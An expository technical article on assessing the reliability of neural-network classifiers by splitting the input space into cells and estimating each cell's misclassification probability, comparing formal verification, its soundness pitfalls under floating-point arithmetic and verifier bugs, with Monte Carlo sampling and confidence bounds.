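# Formal verification and statistical sampling for estimating the probability of misclassification within a cell

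## The quantity to be estimated for each cell

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, such as camera images into "red light" and "green light". Reliability assessment estimates how often a classifier will choose the wrong label in use. For ordinary software, engineers have long estimated the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a program fails the next time it is used. Neural networks, the trained numerical models behind most image classifiers, are harder to assess because their inputs can have thousands of dimensions, and a tiny change to a correctly classified input can make the network choose the wrong label.

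One approach divides the input space into small boxes, or cells, estimates the probability that the network misclassifies an input in each cell, and adds up the estimates, weighting each cell by how often inputs fall in it. The estimate for a cell can come from formal verification or sampling. A formal verifier tries to prove that the cell contains no errors. A sampling method runs the network on random inputs from the cell and estimates the probability of error from the results.

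Zhao, Huang and colleagues proposed a reliability model of this kind in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). Dong, Huang and colleagues extended it to larger image problems in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), and tried it on a simulated underwater vehicle and a wheeled robot that reads traffic signs.

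### From one integral to a sum over cells

The model starts from the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the classifier will receive in use. The same classifier can be reliable for one user and poor for another because they send it different inputs. For example, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Using a weighted average of these scores, a user whose questions resemble the easier set nine times in ten would get about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would get about 59%.

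Write Op(x) for the density of the operational profile at input x, and let I(x) equal 1 if the classifier mislabels x and 0 if it does not. The overall failure probability is then

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx,

with the integral running over the whole input space. Dong and colleagues read λ as a long-run frequency: draw inputs independently from the operational profile for ever, and λ is the share that the classifier gets wrong. The independence matters, and consecutive frames from a single camera would strain it.

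Ordinary test accuracy already provides an estimate of λ if the test set follows the operational profile. But Zhao and colleagues point out that a classifier good enough for critical work rarely errs, so a tester needs a very large labelled sample to estimate λ with confidence. They therefore use each labelled point as a seed and examine the inputs around it as well.

To do that, they cut the input space into m cells that do not overlap and together cover everything. Let Op_i be the probability that the next input falls in cell i, which is the integral of Op(x) over that cell. Inside the cell, dividing Op(x) by Op_i gives a proper probability distribution again. This is the within-cell distribution: how inputs spread out, given that they have landed in cell i. The cell failure probability λ_i is the chance that the classifier mislabels an input drawn from it:

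λ_i = ∫ I(x) [Op(x) / Op_i] dx, taken over cell i.

Multiplying λ_i by Op_i cancels the division and returns exactly the part of the original integral that belongs to cell i. Adding the parts together gives

λ = Σ Op_i λ_i.

Everything so far is exact, because the sum is the law of total probability, which holds for cells of any size or shape. Testers of conventional software used partitions long before anyone applied them to neural networks. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the weighted sum to teams of language-model agents, with groups of similar tasks in place of boxes.

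To define an error, the model assumes that every input in a cell has the same correct label, which is plausible only if the cell is small. Both papers support this assumption by citing Yang and colleagues, who observed that in standard image datasets, the distances between images with different correct labels are several times larger than the perturbations that robustness researchers usually study. A small enough cell around a picture of a dog should therefore contain only pictures of that dog.

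Both papers call λ_i the "unastuteness" of the cell. Researchers usually call a network robust in a region if it gives every input there the same label, right or wrong, so a useless network that labels every input "dog" is perfectly robust. Astuteness is robustness measured against the correct label, and λ_i is one minus the astuteness.

### A square with 62,500 cells

Both papers use a running example from a challenge on assessing AI dependability set by Siemens Mobility, a rail technology company. Each input is a point in the unit square, a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and has one of two labels. Zhao and colleagues count mislabelling in either direction as an error, although if the points stood for traffic lights, calling a red light green would be dangerous and the reverse only a nuisance.

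They estimated a separation of 0.004013 from the smallest distance between differently labelled points in the data. They chose cells with sides of 0.004, just under that separation, so that no two data points with different labels could share a cell. This divides the square into a 250 by 250 grid of 62,500 cells, each with an area of 0.000016 and its own λ_i to estimate.

Suppose the network mislabels a strip 0.0004 wide along one edge of one of these cells. If inputs are spread evenly over the cell, λ_i is the share of its area that the strip covers, which is 0.1. If the operational profile were also uniform over the whole square, Op_i would be 1/62,500 and the cell would add 0.0000016 to λ. The same strip in a cell where inputs fall ten times as often would add ten times as much.

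In the actual example, the plain average of the estimated λ_i was about 0.0030, while the weighted sum was about 0.0049. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to errors clustering near the boundary between the two classes, in the middle of the square, where inputs are also densest. On a second synthetic dataset with a much flatter profile, the two figures were close, at 0.0080 and 0.0083.

Evaluating every cell is infeasible for images, because splitting each pixel's range in just two would divide the space of 28-by-28-pixel images into roughly 10^236 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore evaluate a random sample of boxes, each centred on an image reconstructed from the dataset, and take a weighted average over them. They still estimate λ_i for each box.

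The uniform distribution of inputs within a cell is also an assumption. Both papers conjecture that inputs so close together differ only by noise, which a uniform distribution can describe, and they accept that a safety argument would have to justify this case by case. Real variation inside a small region might follow the lighting, for example, which need not be uniformly distributed. In the cell with the bad strip, λ_i would rise above 0.1 if inputs were concentrated near that edge and fall below it if they were concentrated away from the edge.

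### Two questions about the same cell

A classifying network computes a score for every label and outputs the label with the highest score. The margin of an input is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If the correct label scores 4.1 and its nearest rival 1.3, the margin is 2.8. A negative margin is a misclassification, so that

λ_i = P(margin of X < 0), with X drawn from the within-cell distribution.

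The margin is more informative than the indicator I(x), which can only be 0 or 1, because it also measures how close a correctly labelled input is to being misclassified. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) use the same quantity with the sign reversed in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, where they call it a property function and count ties as errors. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) follows the same convention.

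An assessor can ask whether a cell contains any misclassified input (the existence question) and how probable such inputs are under the within-cell distribution (the probability question). The answer to the probability question is λ_i. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a guide to the field, compares the two questions and groups the existence question with two other worst-case problems: how far one can move from an input before reaching an error, and which error in a region is the most severe.

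The existence question is a special case of the probability question. If a cell contains no misclassified input, I(x) is 0 everywhere in it and λ_i is 0. The converse can fail. A single point or a line across a square cell has no area, so a uniform draw lands on it with probability zero, and errors confined to such a set would leave λ_i at 0. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, express the same gap through the essential supremum, the worst value of a function when sets of probability zero are ignored. This value is never more severe than the true worst case and can be less severe.

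For most networks the gap hardly matters, because their scores, and therefore the margin, vary continuously with the input. If the margin is below zero at some point in the cell, it is also below zero in a small neighbourhood of that point, and the part of the neighbourhood inside the cell has positive probability under a uniform distribution. Misclassified inputs can therefore have total probability zero only if they are all exact ties, with a margin of zero. Apart from that case, the cell contains a misclassified input exactly when λ_i is greater than zero.

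Robey and colleagues also pose an intermediate question, whether the local error probability exceeds a fixed tolerance ρ. Setting ρ to 0 gives the existence question, with the same exception for sets of probability zero. Larger values allow errors that take up little of the region.

Two cells can both contain errors yet have very different probabilities of misclassification. Suppose that, on the unit square, the network mislabels a 0.00001 by 0.00001 patch of one cell and the whole of another. Under the uniform assumption, λ_i is 0.00000625 in the first cell and 1 in the second, a ratio of 160,000. If the cells have equal weights, their contributions to λ differ by the same factor.

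Webb and colleagues make the general case for measuring probability with the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train such a network never to err, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to release. An estimate of how often errors occur is much more useful for that decision than knowing that an error exists, because most applications have some acceptable level of risk.

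Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, extend the argument with a medical example. One network is completely immune to small disturbances on 80% of scans, but random noise from the imaging equipment often makes it misclassify the rest. Another withstands 95% of random disturbances overall but is completely immune on far fewer scans. The first looks better when judged by whether any small disturbance causes a misclassification, but the second would serve patients better.

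This argument no longer applies when someone is deliberately looking for errors. An attacker does not draw inputs from the operational profile, and can exploit a patch with a λ_i of 0.00000625 as well as a large one if they can find it. Zhao therefore links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety and reliability. Asking whether errors exist also has the practical advantage that the answer does not depend on the within-cell distribution, so a wrong assumption about that distribution cannot affect it. But λ concerns inputs that arrive according to the operational profile, and errors inside a cell enter the sum only through λ_i, so an answer about existence is useful to this model only for what it reveals about λ_i.

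### What the model leaves open

Any method for estimating λ_i takes the cell's correct label and the weights Op_i as given. The label comes from labelled data points inside the cell or, if there are none, from a majority vote among the network's own predictions. The weights come from a separate density estimate fitted to data that should represent how the classifier is used.

Otherwise, the model works with any estimation method. Zhao and colleagues describe the cell estimator as "hot-swappable", and Dong and colleagues repeat that a more efficient estimator can replace it without changing the rest of the calculation. They themselves used plain random sampling on the unit square and, for images, switched to the method that Webb and colleagues had adapted for rare errors. They name formal verification as another option and treat the efficiency of the cell estimator as outside the model's scope.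 An assessor therefore has to choose a method for the cells, and the available methods do not all estimate the same quantity.

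## What a verifier's answer says about a cell

A verifier takes a network, a cell and the label that should be correct throughout the cell, and tries to determine whether the margin is positive at every input in the cell. This is the existence question. Because a cell contains infinitely many inputs, the verifier calculates with whole ranges of values at once instead of running the network on each input.

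### Bounding the margin over a whole cell

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, sums the results, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0.

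The simplest verification method is interval arithmetic. A verifier uses the lowest and highest value of each input to calculate the lowest and highest possible value of every neuron in the first layer. It then uses those ranges to calculate the ranges for the second layer, and continues until it has a range for the margin. If the lower end of that range is above zero, the cell contains no errors.

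Suppose a classifier has a single input x, and the cell runs from −1 to 1. The classifier's two hidden neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). The correct label always scores 1.5 and the other label scores h₁ + h₂, so the margin is 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. Within the cell, h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic puts the margin between −0.5 and 1.5. These bounds don't show whether the cell contains an error.

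The cell contains no misclassified inputs, because the margin equals 1.5 − |x|, which never falls below 0.5 in the cell. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.5 because it treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently. The margin could reach −0.5 only if both neurons output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

A verifier that uses linear bounds keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output is at least 0 and at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at l and u. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1 for both neurons, so h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (−x + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these two bounds, x cancels, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, which proves that the cell contains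 no errors.

Linear bounds are rarely exact on larger networks. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) works through an example network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. Over the chosen input box, the network's output ranges from −33 to 18.89, while interval arithmetic gives −56 to 32. The paper's linear bounds raise the lower limit to −42, which closes more than half of the gap to the true minimum.

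The straight-line approximation is needed only for unstable neurons, whose input can be both negative and positive within the cell. If a neuron's input keeps the same sign throughout the cell, its ReLU either passes the input on unchanged or outputs 0, and a straight line describes it exactly. Smaller cells tend to have fewer unstable neurons. If a cell has none, the whole network is linear across it, and linear bounds give the exact minimum of the margin.

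### Splitting a cell into easier cases

When the bounds are too loose to settle a cell, a verifier can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately. Researchers call this procedure branch and bound.

Even with plain interval arithmetic, the verifier can resolve the two-neuron example with one split, on whether the first neuron is on (x ≥ 0) or off (x ≤ 0). If it is on, the second neuron receives −x, which is never positive, so h₂ is 0 and the margin is 1.5 − h₁, which lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If it is off, h₁ is 0 and the margin is 1.5 − h₂, which has the same range. The lower limit is positive in both cases, so the verifier has proved that the whole cell is free of errors.

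On larger networks, the verifier repeats this process. It discards every case with a positive lower limit and splits the remaining cases again. It stops when no cases are left or when it finds an input with a negative margin.

As Marzari and colleagues describe, verifiers split either the neurons, as above, or the input ranges. Halving the range of x in the example would produce the same two cases. Splitting inputs works best when there are few of them, because halving every range once turns a cell with d inputs into 2^d pieces, far too many for an image. Splitting neurons avoids this problem, but the number of cases can still double with each unstable neuron, so 10 unstable neurons can produce 1,024 cases and 40 can produce about a trillion.

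Interval and linear bounds are sound because the lower limit they produce is never above the true minimum of the margin. A positive limit therefore proves that the margin is positive throughout the cell. On their own, these bounds are incomplete because they may leave a cell undecided, but branch and bound over neurons can make them complete. Once the verifier has fixed every unstable neuron as on or off, the network is linear in each remaining case, and standard optimisation methods can find the exact minimum of the margin.

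Other complete verifiers translate the network into a system of constraints and pass it to a general-purpose solver. The meaning of "complete" varies between authors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it approves every error-free region. An error search that approves a region whenever it finds no errors is complete by this definition, even though it is unsound.

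Complete verification can take a very long time. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard even for simple constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, as Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) report in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*. No known method solves every case quickly, and one that did would also give a fast way to solve a large family of other difficult search problems.

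*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set whose designer converted logic puzzles into ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A solution to a puzzle is an assignment of true and false values that satisfies a list of conditions. Each network has a counterexample exactly when its puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every such network would also quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

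NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many cells are much easier to verify. But it means any practical verifier needs a time limit, and some cells may still be undecided when it runs out.

### What each result implies for λ_i

If a verifier proves a cell free of errors, λ_i is 0 however inputs are distributed within the cell. An assessor who relies on a verified result therefore does not need to assume that the distribution is uniform.

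The result depends on the label given to the verifier. For a cell without labelled data, that label comes from a vote among the network's own predictions. Suppose the network gives the same wrong label to every input in such a cell. The vote selects that label, the verifier correctly proves that the network always outputs it, and the assessor records a λ_i of 0 when the true value is 1. Zhao et al. and Dong et al. assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell, which would rule this case out, but the verifier cannot check that assumption.

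If the verifier's result is undecided, λ_i could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The network may classify every input in the cell correctly, with bounds too loose to prove it, as in the two-neuron example before the split. It may also misclassify every input in the cell, if the verifier ran out of time before proving it.

Giving undecided cells the average λ_i of the cells that the verifier settled would be risky. Cells whose minimum margin is close to zero need the tightest bounds, so cells near a decision boundary are likely to be overrepresented among the undecided ones. Without other evidence, the only safe value of λ_i for an undecided cell is 1.

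The bounds themselves occasionally provide more information. If the upper bound on the margin is negative, the network misclassifies every input in the cell, so λ_i is 1. A negative lower bound only limits how bad the worst input could be, and does not show whether any inputs are misclassified or how many.

A counterexample proves that the cell contains an error. Under a uniform distribution, λ_i is then greater than 0, apart from the exact ties described earlier, but the counterexample gives almost no indication of how large λ_i is. Marzari and colleagues criticise formal methods because a single misclassified input, perhaps with one changed pixel, makes the whole region fail verification just as a large area of errors would.

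### How much a counterexample guarantees

A counterexample can give a lower bound on λ_i if the assessor also knows how quickly the margin can change. Suppose the wrong label scores m higher than the correct one at the counterexample, so the margin there is −m. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the margin in the maximum norm, so that if no input coordinate changes by more than t, the margin changes by at most Lt.

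The margin must then stay negative at every input whose coordinates all differ from the counterexample by less than m/L. These inputs form a box with half-width m/L, where half-width is the distance from the centre to a side. If the cell has half-width ε and d dimensions, its volume is (2ε)^d, while the volume of the misclassified box is (2m/L)^d. As long as the whole box fits inside the cell, dividing one volume by the other gives

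λ_i ≥ (m/(Lε))^d under a uniform distribution.

Suppose the correct label in the two-neuron example scores 0.9 instead of 1.5. The margin becomes 0.9 − |x|, and both ε and L are 1. At x = 0.95 the margin is −0.05, so m is 0.05 and the formula guarantees that λ_i is at least 0.05. The true value is 0.1, because the other end of the cell has a second strip of errors of the same size.

If the counterexample lies near the edge of the cell, part of the misclassified box may fall outside the cell. In the worst case, with the counterexample at a corner, only half of the box's width remains inside in each dimension, so the guarantee shrinks to (m/(2Lε))^d.

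The exponent d makes this guarantee useless for images. If the misclassified box is half as wide as the cell, then in two dimensions it covers a quarter of the cell, so λ_i is at least 0.25. In the 784 dimensions of a 28-by-28-pixel image, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only about 10^-236. The true λ_i could be far higher, since the margin may fall much more slowly than L allows, but the counterexample and the Lipschitz constant are not enough to establish that.

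A correctly classified input gives an upper bound on λ_i in the same way. If the margin at that input is g and the box around it fits in the cell, λ_i is at most 1 − (g/(Lε))^d. For images, this bound is almost exactly 1, so knowing one correctly classified image and one misclassified image in the same cell barely constrains λ_i.

Even the conclusion that λ_i is above 0 depends on the within-cell distribution. A verifier usually treats pixel values as continuous, but a camera may record only 256 brightness levels. If a counterexample and all the misclassified inputs around it lie between two recorded levels, the classifier will never receive them in use. The true λ_i could then be 0, although the uniform model gives a positive value. Rounding the counterexample to values the camera can produce and running the network again shows whether the network still misclassifies it.

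### When only part of the cell is verified

A verifier may fail on a whole cell but succeed on a smaller box inside it. Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both expect this to be common, because the regions that formal methods can prove free of errors are normally smaller than their cells. For such cells, both papers suggest conservatively setting λ_i to the proportion of the cell that the robust region covers.

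The rule as written must be a mistake, because λ_i is the probability of failure and the rule would assign 1 to a fully verified cell and 0 to a cell with nothing verified. The safe value is one minus the verified proportion, which treats every input outside the verified box as an error.

Suppose the cell has half-width ε and the verifier has proved that a box of half-width 0.9ε around the centre contains no errors. In two dimensions, the verified box covers 0.9² = 0.81 of the cell, so λ_i is at most 0.19. The rule as written would give 0.81, which is too high but still a valid upper bound.

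In 784 dimensions, the verified box covers 0.9^784 of the cell, or about 1.3×10^-36. The correct limit on the failure probability λ_i is therefore 1 − 1.3×10^-36, which is too close to 1 to be useful. The rule as written would instead set λ_i itself to 1.3×10^-36. This is dangerous because the cell would look almost perfectly safe when the verifier has covered almost none of it.

The verified share is so small because a uniform draw lands in the smaller box only if all 784 pixel values do. Each value has a 90% chance of lying within 0.9ε of the centre, but the chance that all of them do is tiny. To limit λ_i to 0.01, the verified half-width would have to be about 0.999987ε, compared with 0.995ε in two dimensions.

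| Verified half-width | Highest possible λ_i in 2 dimensions | Highest possible λ_i in 784 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | 0.75 | 1 − 10^-236 |
| 0.9ε | 0.19 | 1 − 1.3×10^-36 |
| 0.999ε | 0.002 | 0.54 |
| ε | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that inputs are uniformly distributed within the cell. For any other distribution, λ_i is at most the probability that an input falls outside the verified box. If real inputs cluster closely around the centre, that probability could be small even for images. An assessor would need evidence that inputs cluster this way, and could no longer rely on the volume calculation.

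Making the cells smaller does not remove the problem. A cell that matches the verified box would have a λ_i of 0, but other cells would have to cover the remaining space, where the verifier has proved nothing.

Splitting a cell's input ranges can give tighter bounds in low dimensions. If a verifier divides a square cell into four equal parts and proves three of them free of errors before it times out, the misclassification probability λ_i is at most 0.25 under a uniform distribution. Some methods extend branch and bound in this way to compute proven bounds on the failure probability.

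Verifiers usually take the centre of a box and its half-width, but in the unit-square example, both papers use "radius" for the full side length of a cell. A cell with sides of 0.004 has a half-width of 0.002. Entering 0.004 as the half-width would make the verifier check a box with four times the area, which extends into the neighbouring cells. The verifier could then report a counterexample that lies in another cell and may have the correct label for that cell.

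### When "verified" is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the verifier is sound. A false counterexample is easy to detect by running the network on the reported input and checking the label. A false "verified" is harder to detect and more harmful, because it sets λ_i to 0 in a cell that may contain many errors.

Rounding is one source of false results. The theory behind verifiers uses exact real numbers, but computers usually use floating point, which stores each number with a limited number of binary digits. Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. Szász and colleagues give an example in double precision, the common 64-bit format. Calculating (2^53 + 1) - 2^53 can give 0 because the format cannot represent 2^53 + 1 exactly, while (2^53 - 2^53) + 1 gives 1.

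Carefully built verifiers round lower limits down and upper limits up to account for their own rounding errors, so their proofs hold for the network computed in exact arithmetic. But the deployed classifier also rounds, and it may add numbers in a different order or use a different precision. On parallel hardware, the order can vary between runs. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic can miss values that the deployed network produces, and show that methods based on linear bounds can miss them too.

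They also built networks that exploit this weakness, by adding hidden neurons to a classifier of handwritten digits. These neurons detect the order in which the computer adds numbers, or the precision it uses, and change the network's predictions accordingly. One of these networks scored 98.11% on a graphics processor when it handled ten images at a time, but 0.11% when it handled one at a time, using the same software.

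Szász and colleagues then ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on their altered networks. All ten detected the easiest order-based attack, but none detected the hardest one or the attack based on precision.

The experiment shows what a deliberate attacker could hide from a verifier, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary networks go wrong in this way. Even the hardest order-based attack never took effect in the eight deployment environments the researchers tried. Rounding usually moves an ordinary network's margin only slightly, which matters mainly where the margin is already close to zero. A verifier could guard against this by requiring the margin to exceed a proven limit on the deployed network's rounding error, rather than just zero.

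The hard part is proving that limit. Szász and colleagues show that interval arithmetic is sound for the deployed network if the order of operations is fixed and the verifier follows it exactly, with the same precision and rounding. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is a more recent paper on certifying networks as executed in floating-point arithmetic.

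Verifiers can also check the network's program code, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports a test of general software verifiers on 912 such problems, with a limit of 900 seconds each. The most successful tool solved 371 correctly. Across all the tools, most results were inconclusive and 3% were wrong. The tools often ran out of time or memory, or could not handle certain mathematical functions. This approach checks the code that actually runs, but in 2025 it was neither reliable nor powerful enough to replace specialised verifiers.

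Rounding also affects how counterexamples are checked. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that violated a problem's constraints by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one verifier could then correctly prove that the original problem had no counterexample while another received credit for a counterexample to the loosened version. In 2026, the organisers stopped allowing a tolerance on inputs. If the output of a reported counterexample missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, they did not penalise the verifier that reported it, but they also did not use it as evidence against other verifiers.

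Even this rule relies on one reference program, which does its own rounding. For errors this close to the boundary, whether an input counts as misclassified can depend on the software that runs the network.

Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues report how many incorrect results or missing counterexamples each of the 13 tools had in the main part of the 2026 competition. Five tools had none, and the overall winner had one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and nnenum, which came 11th, had 58. An unfinished tool called Agate had 955. Because the count combines these two kinds of failure, it does not show how many cells a tool falsely declared free of errors.

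The count can also miss false proofs. The organisers usually do not know the correct answer, so they learn that a "verified" result is wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Some test sets leave out most problems with counterexamples. One, based on image-processing networks called vision transformers, excludes the problems where a standard search found an error, and its designers acknowledge that the remaining problems may not expose unsound verifiers.

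Testing soundness directly requires problems with known answers. The logic-puzzle networks provide 50 problems with a counterexample and 50 without one. SoundnessBench, another set in the competition, contains counterexamples that its designers placed where standard searches are unlikely to find them. In the 2025 edition, every problem had a counterexample, so *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) treats any "verified" result as a likely bug.

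Much simpler tools can also be wrong. Some networks come with a small function that certifies whether a slight change to the input could alter the label. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, show that earlier versions of this function could certify outputs wrongly and that an attacker could exploit this. Some of those versions used approximations that do not guarantee a sound answer. Tobler and colleagues wrote a new version in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proving that code meets its specification.

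According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), modern verifiers are so large and complex that proving an entire one correct would be close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can output a proof of each result, which a much smaller program can check. A mistake in the verifier then matters only if the checker accepts a faulty proof.

The checker still has to be trustworthy. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the proof checker supplied with Marabou, a well-known verifier, itself used floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have since built a checker with its own proof of correctness. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing proofs with exact fractions, so that the checker does no rounding.

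Exact proofs protect against bugs and rounding in the verifier, but they apply to the network as computed in exact arithmetic, and the deployed network can behave differently, as the altered digit classifiers did. An assessor can therefore also run the deployed classifier, on its actual hardware and settings, on random inputs from cells the verifier has approved. If even one input is repeatably misclassified, λ_i cannot safely be set to 0 for that cell. This test would quickly have exposed the digit classifier that scored 0.11%, but it could easily miss an error that occupies only a tiny part of a cell.

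## Estimating the failure probability by random sampling

Running a classifier on random inputs from a cell can reveal a verifier's mistakes and also gives an estimate of λ_i. Statisticians call this estimation method simple Monte Carlo.

### Counting errors

The assessor draws n inputs independently from the within-cell distribution, runs the network on each one, and counts the number k that the network misclassifies. The estimate of λ_i is k/n. In the unit-square cell where a mislabelled strip covers a tenth of the area, 1,000 uniform draws should produce about 100 errors and an estimate near 0.1.

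Each draw is like a toss of a biased coin that shows "error" with probability λ_i. A single toss has variance λ_i(1 − λ_i), and averaging n independent tosses divides this by n, so the variance of the estimate is

λ_i(1 − λ_i)/n.

The standard error is the square root of the variance and measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value. For the cell with the strip, it is about 0.0095, so roughly two estimates in three would fall between 0.09 and 0.11.

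This formula does not depend on the number of dimensions. A sample of 1,000 draws from a cell of 784-pixel images gives as much information about λ_i as 1,000 draws from a small square with the same λ_i. Sampling therefore has a large advantage over the volume calculations for partly verified cells, which become useless for images.

Random sampling needs many draws when the failure probability λ_i is small. The relative error, which is the standard error divided by λ_i, is then about 1/√(nλ_i). Since nλ_i is the expected number of errors in the sample, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 errors. If λ_i is 10^-8, that takes about 10^10 draws.

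*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 0.003 seconds per sample for large image classifiers on the graphics processor used. At that speed, 10^10 draws would take almost a year for one cell. Hardware has improved since 2020, but the same number of draws is still needed.

### When the sample contains no errors

If all n draws are correct, the estimate is 0, although λ_i may be positive. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a failure probability of 1% and 100 independent draws. The chance that none of the draws fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so 100 draws without a failure are weak evidence that the failure probability is below 1%.

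The same calculation gives an upper bound on λ_i. The probability of n correct draws is (1 − λ_i)^n, which falls as λ_i rises. The 95% bound is the value of λ_i at which this probability has fallen to 0.05:

(1 − λ_i)^n = 0.05, so λ_i = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It is 0.0295 after 100 correct draws and 0.0030 after 1,000.

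The 95% means that if many assessors tested the same cell in this way, at most 5% of them would report a bound below the true λ_i. It does not mean that λ_i has a 95% chance of lying below any particular reported bound.

| λ_i | Draws needed to estimate it within about 10% | Error-free draws needed to show that λ_i is no higher, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 29 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 2,995 |
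| 10^-6 | 100 million | 3 million |
| 10^-8 | 10 billion | 300 million |

When errors are rare, showing that λ_i is small takes about a thirtieth as many draws as measuring it. But the upper bound on λ_i never reaches 0 with a finite sample, so sampling cannot replace a proof that a cell is free of errors.

The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the calculation to samples with errors. Its upper limit U is the value of λ_i at which k or fewer errors in n draws would have a probability of exactly 5%. Writing C(n, j) for the number of ways to choose which j of the n draws fail, U solves

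Σ C(n, j) U^j (1 − U)^(n − j) = 0.05, summed over j from 0 to k.

When k is 0, the left side reduces to (1 − U)^n, which gives the no-failure bound again. With one error in 1,000 draws, the limit is 0.0047, and with three it is 0.0077.

The same reasoning applied to k or more errors gives a lower limit. For a two-sided 95% interval, the assessor allows 2.5% at each end, so three errors in 1,000 draws give an interval from 0.0006 to 0.0087. The interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time for any sample size and any λ_i. It is usually a little wider than necessary because the number of errors must be a whole number.

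### How a clean sample becomes a perfect cell

Zhao and colleagues use a different calculation on the unit square. For each cell, they record the estimate k/n and its variance, estimated from the same sample. They treat the estimate as normally distributed, which is a good approximation when the sample contains many errors and many correct answers. Dong and colleagues use the same formulas.

If every draw from a cell is classified correctly, the estimate of λ_i is 0, and so is its estimated variance, because the results do not vary. The model therefore treats λ_i as known to be exactly 0, as if a verifier had proved the cell free of errors. With n = 1,000, however, the exact 95% upper bound on λ_i is still 0.003.

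This carries through to the uncertainty in λ. Both papers calculate the variance of λ by adding three terms for each cell:

E[λ_i]² V[Op_i] + E[Op_i]² V[λ_i] + V[λ_i] V[Op_i],

where E is an estimate and V its variance. Each term contains either the estimate of λ_i or its variance, so a cell with a clean sample adds nothing. Even the uncertainty about how often inputs fall in the cell disappears.

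The damage can be small across many cells, because the estimates of λ_i and of its variance are both correct on average. Some cells with rare errors will yield samples with no errors and get estimates that are too low, but others will happen to yield an error and get estimates that are too high. Over 62,500 cells these mistakes largely cancel, provided that the samples contain a fair number of errors in total and no single cell dominates the sum.

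The method fails when those conditions do not hold. Suppose one cell receives a tenth of all inputs and has a λ_i of 0.002, so that it adds 0.0002 to λ. About one in seven samples of 1,000 inputs from this cell will contain no errors, and the assessor will record the cell's contribution as 0 with no uncertainty. If the samples from all the cells contain no errors, the model's estimate of λ and its upper confidence bound are both 0. This is most likely to happen with a highly reliable classifier, which is the kind these models are meant to assess.

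The normal approximation also gives upper bounds that are too low when a sample contains only a few errors. For three errors in 1,000 draws, its one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.0058, compared with the exact limit of 0.0077.

Separately, the published upper bound for the unit square does not match the papers' formula. Both papers list an estimate of 0.004891 for λ, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give about 0.0088. The listed bound matches the estimate plus 1.96 times 0.000004, so either the variance column contains standard deviations or the calculation left out the square root. The results for the two other synthetic datasets show the same pattern.

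For images, Dong and colleagues leave the variance of each λ_i out of the formula because they assume most of the uncertainty comes from the random choice of boxes. This is fairly reasonable, because sampling noise within the boxes also makes their estimates differ more from one another, and the formula measures those differences. But if the estimate is 0 for every selected box, the formula again gives a variance of 0.

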